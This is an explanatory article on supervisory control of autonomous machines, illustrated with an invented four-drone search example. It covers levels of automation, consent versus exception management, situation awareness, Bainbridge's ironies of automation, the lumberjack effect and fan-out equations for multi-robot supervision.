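# Mixed-initiative human-machine teaming: supervising autonomous machines without directly controlling them

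## What is an operator who is neither a controller nor a bystander?

In mixed-initiative human-machine teaming, a person and one or more partly autonomous machines work on the same job, and either side may start an action, ask a question or take over a task. The person sets goals, monitors the machines and occasionally intervenes, while the machines do the moment-to-moment control. The person's role is usually called supervisory control. Drone commanders, remote staff of driverless-car fleets and programmers who run several software agents at once all work this way. Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers and psychologists who studied undersea vehicles and airliner cockpits from the 1970s to the 1990s.

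### Five minutes with four drones

In an invented example, one operator supervises four drones searching for a hiker missing in a mountain valley. She first draws a box around the north slope on her map and assigns Drone 1 to it. This takes her 40 seconds, and software works out the flight lines. She then glances at the batteries and tracks on her screen six times, for about five seconds each time.

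At 2 minutes 10 seconds, Drone 3 requests permission to descend because its heat camera has picked up a warm patch under some trees. It will hold its height until the operator approves. She studies the image for 35 seconds and approves. Meanwhile, at 2:25, Drone 4 has sent a notice that in 30 seconds it will reroute over the ridge to avoid rain unless she cancels the change. She gets to the notice with ten seconds left, remembers that a rescue helicopter is due over that ridge, cancels the change and drags the route around the other side of the rain. This takes another 25 seconds. Two of her six glances have gone to Drone 2, which has not required any action.

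If she had been steering Drone 4 with a stick, under manual control, she would have seen the rain early, but nobody would have been supervising the other three drones. A liaison officer who sits beside her and watches the same map is a mere observer. He may understand the search better than she does, but nothing he notices changes a route unless he tells her. Unlike him, she has control authority, the power to decide what a machine does next and to have that decision take effect in time. Timing matters because eleven seconds later she would still have had a cancel button, but the drone would already have turned.

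### Undersea arms and the ten levels

The classic statement of supervisory control is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm with sensors that a person operates from a distance. Divers were reaching depths where the work became seriously dangerous, remote arms were slow and clumsy, and nobody could build a robot that could do one-off underwater jobs by itself. Adding a modest computer to the arm and leaving the planning to a person seemed a practical compromise.

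A manipulator that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were developing at about that time illustrates this division of labour. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded the grip and entered a short program to turn the nut 180 degrees and then pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the computer repeated the turn. Otherwise the nut was free, and control of the arm returned to the operator. From then on the operator could start the routine with one button, watch it run, and take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Taking over was awkward, though, because the stick and the arm had usually ended up in different positions.

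Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-level scale of automation, from the person doing everything to the machine deciding and acting alone. The table groups neighbouring levels and uses the shortened wording that most later writers use.

| Level | What the computer does | Search-drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | The operator steers by stick and chooses every turn |
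| 2–4 | Offers all the options (2), a few of them (3) or one suggestion (4); the person decides | Software lists three flight patterns for the north slope and the operator picks one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Drone 3 holds its height until the operator allows the descent |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes | Drone 4's new route takes effect after 30 seconds |
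| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or when its program selects the event for reporting (9) | A drone switches to its spare camera and reports the switch afterwards |
| 10 | Decides and acts, with no role for the person | A drone with an almost empty battery lands, and no command will stop it |

The scale fits single decisions better than whole machines. The operator in the valley dealt with level 5 and level 6 within the same minute, and her drones were presumably keeping themselves upright at level 10 throughout. Aviation has the same mixture. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum on airliner cockpits, gives the example of a pilot who sets thrust by hand while an autopilot steers. Billings preferred to speak of a continuum from control to management, and he doubted that any aircraft of the day sat at either end of it: a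 "manually" flown jet has automatic devices damping its yaw, and a remotely piloted vehicle still has somebody at a ground station. (Whether one ladder can describe such arrangements at all is a dispute that belongs with the question of who hands control to whom.)

### Consent, exception and the loop

Most of the practical argument concerns levels 5 and 6. At level 5, management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the person's approval. At level 6, management by exception, the machine acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. Billings's own definition of management by exception sets no time limit, and the automation does everything the mission needs unless the pilot objects. His example was the flight management computer, which would fly an entire programmed route if the crew did not intervene. His example of management by consent was the Airbus A320,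 which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising height without an action by the pilot. This was the earliest case he knew of in aircraft automation.

The two arrangements fail differently when the operator is too busy to answer. Drone 3 hovers and drains its battery because silence counts as a refusal, while Drone 4 flies into the helicopter's path because silence counts as permission. By choosing between the arrangements, the designer determines which mistake an overloaded operator will make.

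*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent to management by exception or full automation, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception under high time pressure, under high workload and for less critical tasks. The shift for minor tasks seems sensible, but the other two are more troubling, because a rushed and overloaded pilot is also the one most likely to miss the chance to veto. In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots reported that automation had at some time surprised them. These findings rest on the pilots' opinions and recollections, and don't show which arrangement produces fewer errors.

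Billings wanted consent explored further because it keeps pilots aware of what the system is about to do. But he insisted that the consent be informed, and he thought nobody yet knew how to stop it "becoming perfunctory". An operator who approves forty descents in an hour without opening the images is nominally at level 5 but in practice somewhere near level 7.

Military and policy writers usually describe the same distinction in terms of loops. A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act without her approval, and "on the loop" if it acts by itself while she watches and can stop it. These correspond roughly to consent and exception. In the older engineering sense, a loop is a feedback loop, in which a system senses, compares and corrects. These loops are nested, so that the innermost keeps the drone level, a wider one keeps it on its track, and the widest determines which slope to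 search. A supervisor takes part only in the outer loop, so she can be "in the loop" in the policy sense while having no part in most of the engineer's loops.

### When either side may start

In mixed-initiative teaming, either the operator or the machine can start an action. Nothing described so far requires the machine to do so. The undersea arm, for example, moved only when the operator pressed the button to run its routine.

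The term "mixed-initiative" comes from research on dialogue. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace it to a 1970 tutoring program that conversed with students. The most commonly cited definition comes from *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues. It describes a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. Marti Hearst, who introduced the essays, came to the subject through AIDE, an assistant for a statistics package that suggested next steps to the analyst and also took the analyst's direction. James Allen's version adds a condition that matters more for robots: in the most general case, the roles are "not determined in advance", and the parties negotiate them as they solve the problem.

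That condition separates mixed initiative from a fixed division of tasks. Under a fixed division, the operator might always choose the search areas and plan the routes, while the drones always fly them. Jiang and Arkin split a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and count the phases in which both the human and the robot may take the initiative. They call a team with no shared phases "disjoint", which is the fixed division just described. One shared phase makes the team "slightly joint", two "mostly joint" and all three "significantly joint". In the valley, only the operator sets goals and only the drones fly, but either can start a change of route, so planning is the one shared phase and the team is "slightly joint".

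Jiang and Arkin add a stricter requirement, that each member must have the authority to intervene and seize the initiative from the other. They complain that many systems called mixed-initiative are one-sided, because the human can take over from the robot but never the reverse. In *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) instead treat the software agent as always subordinate to its human supervisor, as a soldier is to a commander. They still call the arrangement mixed-initiative because person and agent share decisions in real time.

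The disagreement looks smaller once we distinguish initiative from authority. Drone 4 took the initiative when it replaced a route the operator had accepted, but for 30 seconds the operator kept the authority to overrule it. Similarly, a soldier who acts on his own reading of an order takes the initiative without becoming the commander. So a team can have mixed initiative even when only one side has final authority, and most of the military work uses the term this way. Jiang and Arkin's stricter test still identifies a real distinction, because an emergency system that takes the controls from an inattentive driver has authority as well as initiative, at least for a few seconds.

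### Measuring awareness and workload

Whether the operator can use her authority depends on what she knows and how much else she has to do. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer and later chief scientist of the US Air Force, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. When the notice from Drone 4 appeared, the operator needed all three to block the new route: she had to see that it crossed the ridge, realise that the helicopter was using that airspace, and work out that the drone and the helicopter would be there at the same time.

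In the standard test of an operator's awareness, researchers run the task in a simulator, freeze it at moments that she cannot predict and blank the screens. They then ask her questions such as which drone has the lowest battery, which has left its assigned area and which will have to come home first. They score her answers against the simulator's record, so the result does not depend on her own opinion of her awareness, which may be badly wrong. The method is limited because researchers can hardly freeze a real search, and because the questions test memory, whereas a good operator may not bother to memorise a battery level that she can find in half a second.

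Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and time. The commonest measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. The operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and her own performance (where a high number means a poor one). She then goes through the fifteen possible pairs and says which of the two contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks an item is its weight *w*, and with *r* for the rating the overall score is

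workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Suppose the drone operator rates mental demand 80 (weight 5), time pressure 70 (weight 4), effort 60 (weight 3), performance 40 (weight 2), frustration 50 (weight 1), and physical demand 10 (weight 0). Her weighted score is 990/15, or 66, while a plain average of the six ratings is about 52. Many researchers skip the weighting to save time, so scores from different experiments are not always comparable.

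A cruder measure is the share of time the operator is busy, which can be timed with a stopwatch. In her five minutes, she spent 40 seconds on the goal, 30 on glances, 35 on the request and 25 on the override, a total of 130 seconds out of 300, or 43%. This measure is easy to collect and requires no introspection, but it counts hard and easy minutes equally and leaves out any thinking she did while her hands were still.

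The remaining approach is to record physiological signals such as pupil size, heart rhythm and electrical activity at the scalp. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes this in its history of the field as operator functional state classification, which means inferring the operator's condition from such signals. The signals can be read continuously without interrupting the operator. They could also trigger automation, since adaptive systems, as Barnes and colleagues describe, can monitor the operator's cognitive state and take over functions when she is overloaded. However, light also affects pupil size and coffee affects heart rhythm, and a signal that distinguishes a busy operator from an idle one in a laboratory may not do so in a truck at night.

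### Responsibility without continuous contact

Billings based his scheme on the civil aviation axiom that the pilot in command bears ultimate responsibility for the flight and has essentially unlimited authority to discharge it. He derived from this that the pilot must be involved in order to command, must be informed in order to be involved, and must be able to monitor the automation because it fails in unpredicted ways. A person with her hands on the controls meets most of these requirements through the work itself. A supervisor keeps the responsibility and some of the authority, but loses the continuous contact with the task that used to keep her informed.

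An operator may hold only some of the authority, even where the rules assign all of it. Barnes and colleagues hold that every combat system is subject to ultimate human control, but concede that human agreement to each decision may be impractical when conditions change rapidly. They cite missile defence, where the operator can override the automation until a critical moment, after which the system fires by itself. Designers can also remove authority in advance. Billings observed that when flight-control software enforces a limit the pilot cannot exceed, the designer has taken ultimate command, although the pilot's formal responsibility is unchanged.

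Regaining the lost contact adds to the operator's workload. Drone 2 received ten seconds of attention in five minutes, about 3% of the time, and the operator would probably do badly on a freeze test about it. Watching each drone's video for an extra 30 seconds would add 120 seconds of work and raise the share of time she is busy from 43% to 83%, leaving little room for a second request that arrives while she is handling the first. Cutting the glances would give her more slack but a weaker grasp of whatever she has to deal with next. Better displays and automation can ease this tradeoff, but one operator with four drones cannot avoid it entirely. Adding machines makes it worse, and the limit on how many she can supervise is called fan-out. Long quiet spells cause a further loss of awareness and skill, known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

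One approach is to leave the operator with real work to do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) objects to assigning each task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine, and examines intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. Billings similarly proposed requiring pilots to enable each new phase of a flight. Drawing on his long experience with pilots, he also warned that they will resent, and find ways around, any task whose only purpose is to check that they are still in the cockpit.

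## Why is it hard to step in after a spell of watching?

Suppose the drone operator's four drones fly for the first three hours of her next shift without a request. Then one loses its position signal, and she has to fly it home by hand. She will probably do this more slowly and clumsily than a pilot who had been flying it all along. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. Some of its causes take effect within minutes, others over months.

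### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial process plants. She argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much of the plant as possible. This removes the easy part of the operator's job and leaves the harder tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, many of which involve dealing with abnormal conditions.

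The operator of an automated plant watches the system and, if it goes wrong, calls someone more experienced or takes over. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the plant behaves, and an understanding of what it is doing at that moment. People gain all three by running the plant, which the operator no longer does. Taking over is also harder than ordinary running because something has probably failed and the usual actions may not work, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

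Companies install computers that decide faster than a person and take more into account, so nobody can check each decision as it is made. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may have no good standard for doing so.

Most of this is reasoning from a few studies and plant practice, and it does not apply everywhere. Hard cases don't always have to go to a person. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. The ironies she describes matter most where stopping is expensive or dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight.

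### Minutes and months

Attention declines fastest. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement and still disagree about its cause. A tired watcher may become worse at telling a fault from a normal reading (a loss of sensitivity). Or she may see faults as well as before but, having met so few, want more evidence before reporting one (a change in response bias). Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that the decline does not always come from lost sensitivity. Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replies that their unusual task could not properly measure changes in sensitivity or response bias, and that they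 neglected earlier research on what watchers expect to see. The cause presumably affects the remedy, since a rest might restore sensitivity but would do little for someone who has stopped expecting faults.

Complacency is different, because a complacent operator may be alert and busy with another task. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been consistently reliable were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation had varied in reliability. When the gauges were their only task, people caught the failures efficiently with either kind of automation. So the misses came from where people had put their attention. Moving attention away from automation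 that has always worked is fairly sensible, but it makes a failure easier to miss.

Driving research shows a similar pattern. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers' situation awareness got worse than in manual driving once they took up other tasks. The results for partial automation are less uniform. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe a literature in which some studies found many more glances away from the road and others did not. (People who approve a software agent's requests out of habit may be showing the same complacency.)

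An operator's picture of the situation can also go stale within minutes, even while she is looking at the screen. Bainbridge points out that a working operator carries in her head the conclusions she has drawn from the readings, such as which tank will fill first and what she will have to do about it, rather than the readings themselves. These conclusions take time to build up, so operators in manually run plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once has not had that time. Automation can make this worse by hiding a slow fault, because a controller that keeps correcting for a leak also keeps the gauge steady until it can correct no further.

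Skill and long-term knowledge fade more slowly, over months without practice. Bainbridge writes that experienced operators move a plant to a new setting with very few adjustments and the output goes smoothly to its target, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again, and when the output swings, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Bainbridge also reports a worry at the time that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

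She gives no measurements of how quickly skill fades, and airline pilots seem to lose different skills from the ones she stressed. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and control handling were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

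These causes can occur separately. A relief operator who has just walked in is alert and well practised but doesn't yet know what is happening. Someone who has monitored for three years may understand the situation very well and still handle the controls badly.

### What happens when the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the effect directly. Student volunteers solved navigation problems with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Its help ranged across five levels, from none to full automation, with management by consent and management by exception in between. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide without it.

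People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. They had noticed the relevant information about as well but understood it less. The effect was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Workload did not differ much, there was no second task to distract them, and the time was too short for anyone to have lost a skill. Endsley and Kiris attribute the effect to passively receiving a decision instead of actively working it out, which leaves a person with the facts but without the conclusions that Bainbridge's working operators carry in their heads.

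Their experiment is one of 18 in a 2014 meta-analysis that remains the main quantitative evidence. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, calls the meta-analysis's conclusion the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The work has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation (DOA) rises as the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages.

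Too few of the original papers reported effect sizes for the analysts to average them, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed a rank correlation, Kendall's τ. It is +1 if every increase in automation went with a higher score, −1 if every increase went with a lower score, and 0 if there was no trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Direction in single experiments |
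|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no trend, 1 worse |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no trend, 1 better |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no trend, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no trend, 2 higher |

The improvement in routine work is well supported. The decline in performance when automation fails is reasonably well supported, though by only nine experiments. The evidence for lower workload and lower awareness is weak, since the fall in workload just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the fall in awareness just passed it. Because the method uses ranks, it shows the direction of a trend but not its size, such as whether an operator loses half a second or half a minute.

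The analysts also looked at six experiments in which the more automated condition went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions. In these, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This suggests that designers should let anyone who may have to take over keep some part in choosing what to do. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

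### Control-room crews

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that this pattern would hold for professionals in realistic work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report an experiment in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews carried out procedures manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Crews had higher situation awareness with more automation, the reverse of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance when the automation failed did not appear.

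Jamieson and Skraaning set this experiment beside three others in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), their slides for a talk two years earlier. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video, logs and interviews for moments when crews had dropped out of the loop. They found 17 probable episodes, compared with 127 cases in which the crew had stayed in the loop. Plant experts reviewed the 17 episodes and did not find the expected loss of performance.

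Another of the studies found that automated procedures made routine work faster, with no drop in performance when the automation failed. This is weaker evidence because, according to one slide, the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. The slides are also inconsistent, since a summary table lists the participants as licensed operators.

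Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the crew experiment. They pointed out that the computer support never failed. A valve in the plant failed instead, so the experiment tested whether a working aid helps with a plant fault, and a better aid might well help more. That description is fair, but plant faults with a working aid are surely common, and the result matters for them. The experiment didn't test how a crew copes when the aid itself gives wrong advice or goes blank.

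Their objection to the awareness measure seems stronger. The questionnaire asked operators which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. So the experiment's most surprising finding, that awareness rose, may have little to do with the awareness an operator needs in a takeover.

They also note that the experiment included only eight crews, so it could have missed a real difference. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because measured performance had not changed, yet they marked them in their own slides as support for the lumberjack model.

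In a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion. Their doubts also rest on a broader argument from an earlier exchange, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks cannot predict performance in a control room. That may be true, but data from eight crews cannot establish it. Their study is stronger evidence that researchers had rarely tested the lumberjack effect on professionals than that professionals are immune to it.

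### Students and experts

Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel new to the task, and only three used experts. Students can reasonably stand in for experts on some questions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments on using novices for control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. *Novices as models of expert operators* concludes from this programme that suitably adapted tasks put comparable mental demands on both groups, so students can help find workload problems.

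Laboratory experiments could overstate the difficulty of recovering from a failure in some respects and understate it in others. Licensed crews have years of training, written procedures and colleagues who may notice what one person misses, all of which should make recovery easier. But a student who learned the task that morning has no old skill to lose, so these experiments don't test Bainbridge's argument that operators gradually lose skills they don't use. Most laboratory sessions also contain several failures, and people get better at catching them after the first, whereas a real operator may wait years for her first one.

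Newer work has not settled this. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) return to automated procedures in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, but concentrate on workload and trust. Another nuclear experiment compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found roughly the textbook result, with better performance and lower workload but also lower situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues observe that accident reports often mention lost awareness too, though such reports leave out the many occasions when a crew noticed in time and recovered. A designer cannot safely assume that professional operators will escape the trade-off, but has no good estimate of its size for them.

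### Telling people to pay attention

Bainbridge gives several reasons why it doesn't work to tell operators, after an accident, to watch more carefully. The half-hour limit on attention applies even to motivated people, so motivating them further won't remove it. Managers have tried to enforce attention by requiring operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Watching a stable display also doesn't give operators the practice they need to take over. An operator with several machines can watch one more closely only by watching the others less.

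Bainbridge suggests using alarms for monitoring, with alarms on the alarms where a rare event needs a quick response, but it is then unclear who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. Another common suggestion is to add artificial events so that the operator has something to find. She warns that operators will stop trusting the computer if these events look like computer failures. Checking everything also adds work. In a 1980 study by Ephrath that she cites, operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

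Of the remedies, training has the strongest case, although the evidence is patchy. According to Bainbridge, a crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but trainees need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions, and one that changes over time to learn to recognise faults that develop gradually. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wants trainees to practise general strategies for working out what is wrong. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the plant to supply intelligence. In some experiments, trainees experienced automation failures during training, which changed how they used the automation afterwards. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis did this, so its estimate of how much performance suffers when automation fails applies to people who were unprepared for a failure.

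Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, though she cites no trial of the idea. It should help them keep their skills, and would also refresh their picture of the plant for a while. The airline pilots' handling skills lasted better than their navigating and diagnosing, which suggests that these periods should include all three. Operators may welcome the work. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

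Rotating operators is a natural response to the half-hour limit, but it conflicts with the time each operator needs to understand what the process is doing. If a new operator takes over every 30 minutes and needs 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to get a feel for the process, two people must be present for between half the shift and all of it. Without that overlap, each new operator is more alert than the one they replace but understands the current situation less well. Bainbridge's figures come from process plants. A simpler system might need only a brief handover, but someone would have to measure that before relying on it.

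## How many machines can one person supervise?

The operator in the valley spent 130 of her 300 seconds on four drones, or about 32 seconds per drone. At that rate, five minutes would have been enough for nine drones. But with only four, the notice from Drone 4 had already waited 20 of its 30 seconds while she studied the image from Drone 3. Estimates of fan-out, the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively, start from this kind of calculation. Much of the later research tries to explain why the calculated number differs from the number an operator can actually supervise.

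### A budget of seconds

Olsen and Goodrich worked out the basic calculation in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). When a user turns from a robot to something else, the robot gradually becomes less effective, for example because it drifts off its route or stops at an obstacle. The neglect time (NT) is how long its effectiveness takes to fall below an acceptable minimum. The interaction time (IT) is how long the user must then attend to the robot to bring its effectiveness back up.

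A full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the robot takes up IT of it, so its share of the user's time is IT/(NT + IT). Olsen and Goodrich call this share robot attention demand. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole of the user's time:

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose the operator can leave each drone alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds to deal with it. Fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. She attends to Drone 1 for 20 seconds, then to six others for 20 seconds each, and gets back to Drone 1 just as its 120 seconds run out.

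Designers can increase the number of robots one person can supervise by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but Olsen and Goodrich warn against pursuing neglect time alone. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its user can neglect it for longer, but the search also takes longer. A robot that accepted orders as statements in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the statements could take so long that the user would be worse off.

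Some tasks also don't benefit from more machines. If there are only two targets, a third robot doesn't help, and robots that all start in the same corner get in one another's way. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation. It can make an operator's fan-out look low even when she has time to spare.

### Active machines that still need watching

Neglect time turned out to be hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first tried putting a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, giving it a random goal and timing how long it made progress. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that this was because people who saw a robot heading for a dead end redirected it before it got stuck. They also set nearer goals because they didn't trust the robots to sort out small problems. A user who distrusts a robot's distance measurements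 may also watch it to make sure it stops in the right place, and so isn't free to attend to another robot even though this one is acting alone.

Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the equation is

fan-out = AT/IT.

If *O* is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is working, then AT = *O* × IT + NT, and dividing by IT gives fan-out = NT/IT + *O*. This result equals the original equation when the robot works throughout the interaction, and is one machine lower when the robot stands still during it. A moving car needs steering almost constantly, so its neglect time is close to zero and a driver's fan-out is 1. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out, although it does nothing during the setup.

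Olsen and Wood tested the equation by holding races. They offered cash prizes because some of their earlier paid volunteers had just waited for the time to run out. Eight people raced at a time, each using 18 simulated robots to find and touch ten targets in a maze. A "simple" robot stopped at any obstacle, a "bounce" robot glanced off and kept trying, and a "plan" robot worked out a route around obstacles within range of its sensors. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once.

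| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, 35% | Interaction effort, 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 2.69 |

Interaction effort in the table is activity time divided by measured fan-out. It stands in for interaction time, much of which the user spends thinking. All the robots had the same controls, so if the equation is right, the effort should be the same for all of them. The differences were not statistically significant, which supports the equation only indirectly because nobody timed the interactions themselves.

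The same controls gave a fan-out of five in a cluttered maze and nine in a more open one, so a figure such as "one person can supervise nine robots" means little unless the task is specified. Fan-out also depends on the screen. When Olsen and Wood lowered its resolution so that people had to scroll, interaction effort rose by 25% to 46%. With the fastest simple robots, fan-out fell to 0.89, which means people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

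These robots never crashed, and Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less and interrupt them sooner. Their version of fan-out has nevertheless lasted. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, describes it as the way researchers estimate how many drones one person can control.

### Machines that wait

Both equations assume that the operator turns to each machine as soon as it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption and divided a machine's waiting into three kinds:

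- interaction wait time (WTI), while the operator works out what to do about this machine and tells it;
- queue wait time (WTQ), while she is busy with another machine;
- wait time from lost situation awareness (WTSA), while the machine needs her and she has not noticed.

In the valley, Drone 3's 35 seconds of hovering were interaction wait time, and Drone 4's 20 seconds were queue wait time. If the operator had been idle and overlooked the notice, the delay would have been WTSA. The revised equations are

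WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

fan-out = NT/(IT(WTI) + WT) + 1.

The first sum covers every queue that builds up, and the second covers every period in which the operator fails to notice a problem. The notation IT(WTI) means that interaction time already includes the machine's wait during the interaction, not that the two are multiplied. If each drone in the illustration waits another 20 seconds per cycle, fan-out falls from 7 to 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

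Putting all the waiting in the denominator treats it as time taken from the operator. This is roughly right for unnoticed problems, because she was free and the time was wasted. But it counts queueing time twice. While Drone 4 waits, she is working on Drone 3, and the budget already includes those seconds as interaction time for Drone 3. If waiting does no harm, a queue even makes room for more machines. In the illustration, 20 seconds of queueing lengthens the cycle from 140 to 160 seconds, which is enough for eight drones at 20 seconds each.

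A Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, similarly finds that the maximum team size is always equal to or higher than the ordinary fan-out estimate, based on mathematics and simulation. So the number of machines one person can supervise depends on what a machine loses by waiting. A robot surveying a field loses a little time, while a drone circling near an air-defence battery may be shot down. Cummings and Mitchell had situations like the drone's in mind, and offered their equation as a conservative upper limit, not a prediction of the exact number.

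They tested it on 12 people, most of them military officers or cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air-defence targets. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most conditions, gave the orders to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with thirteen. The participants had one of four kinds of computer support:

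- a table of times and targets (manual);
- the same information as a coloured timeline (passive);
- a timeline that also marked busy periods ahead and recommended changes (active);
- management by exception for arming and firing, with 30 seconds to veto (superactive).

Interaction waits averaged 81.5 seconds, queue waits 35.0 seconds and waits caused by unnoticed problems 263.7 seconds. In these last cases, a participant had typically forgotten to fire and left a drone circling, or had let one fly into a threat area. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their equation, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the computer support. The smallest drop was under management by exception, but participants still had to notice when a route needed changing,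 and a veto window doesn't help with a problem the software hasn't raised.

The active support backfired. Participants kept adjusting the schedule to remove busy periods the computer had marked, which sometimes created new ones. Meanwhile, they missed drones that needed help, and long queues built up late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these participants were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

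The percentages are much less certain than they look, because only three people used each kind of support. The study also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so time when a drone had a problem and the participant did nothing counted as unnoticed, even if the participant was thinking about the problem. This could have inflated the largest of the three waits, though it probably wouldn't be small even after correcting for this.

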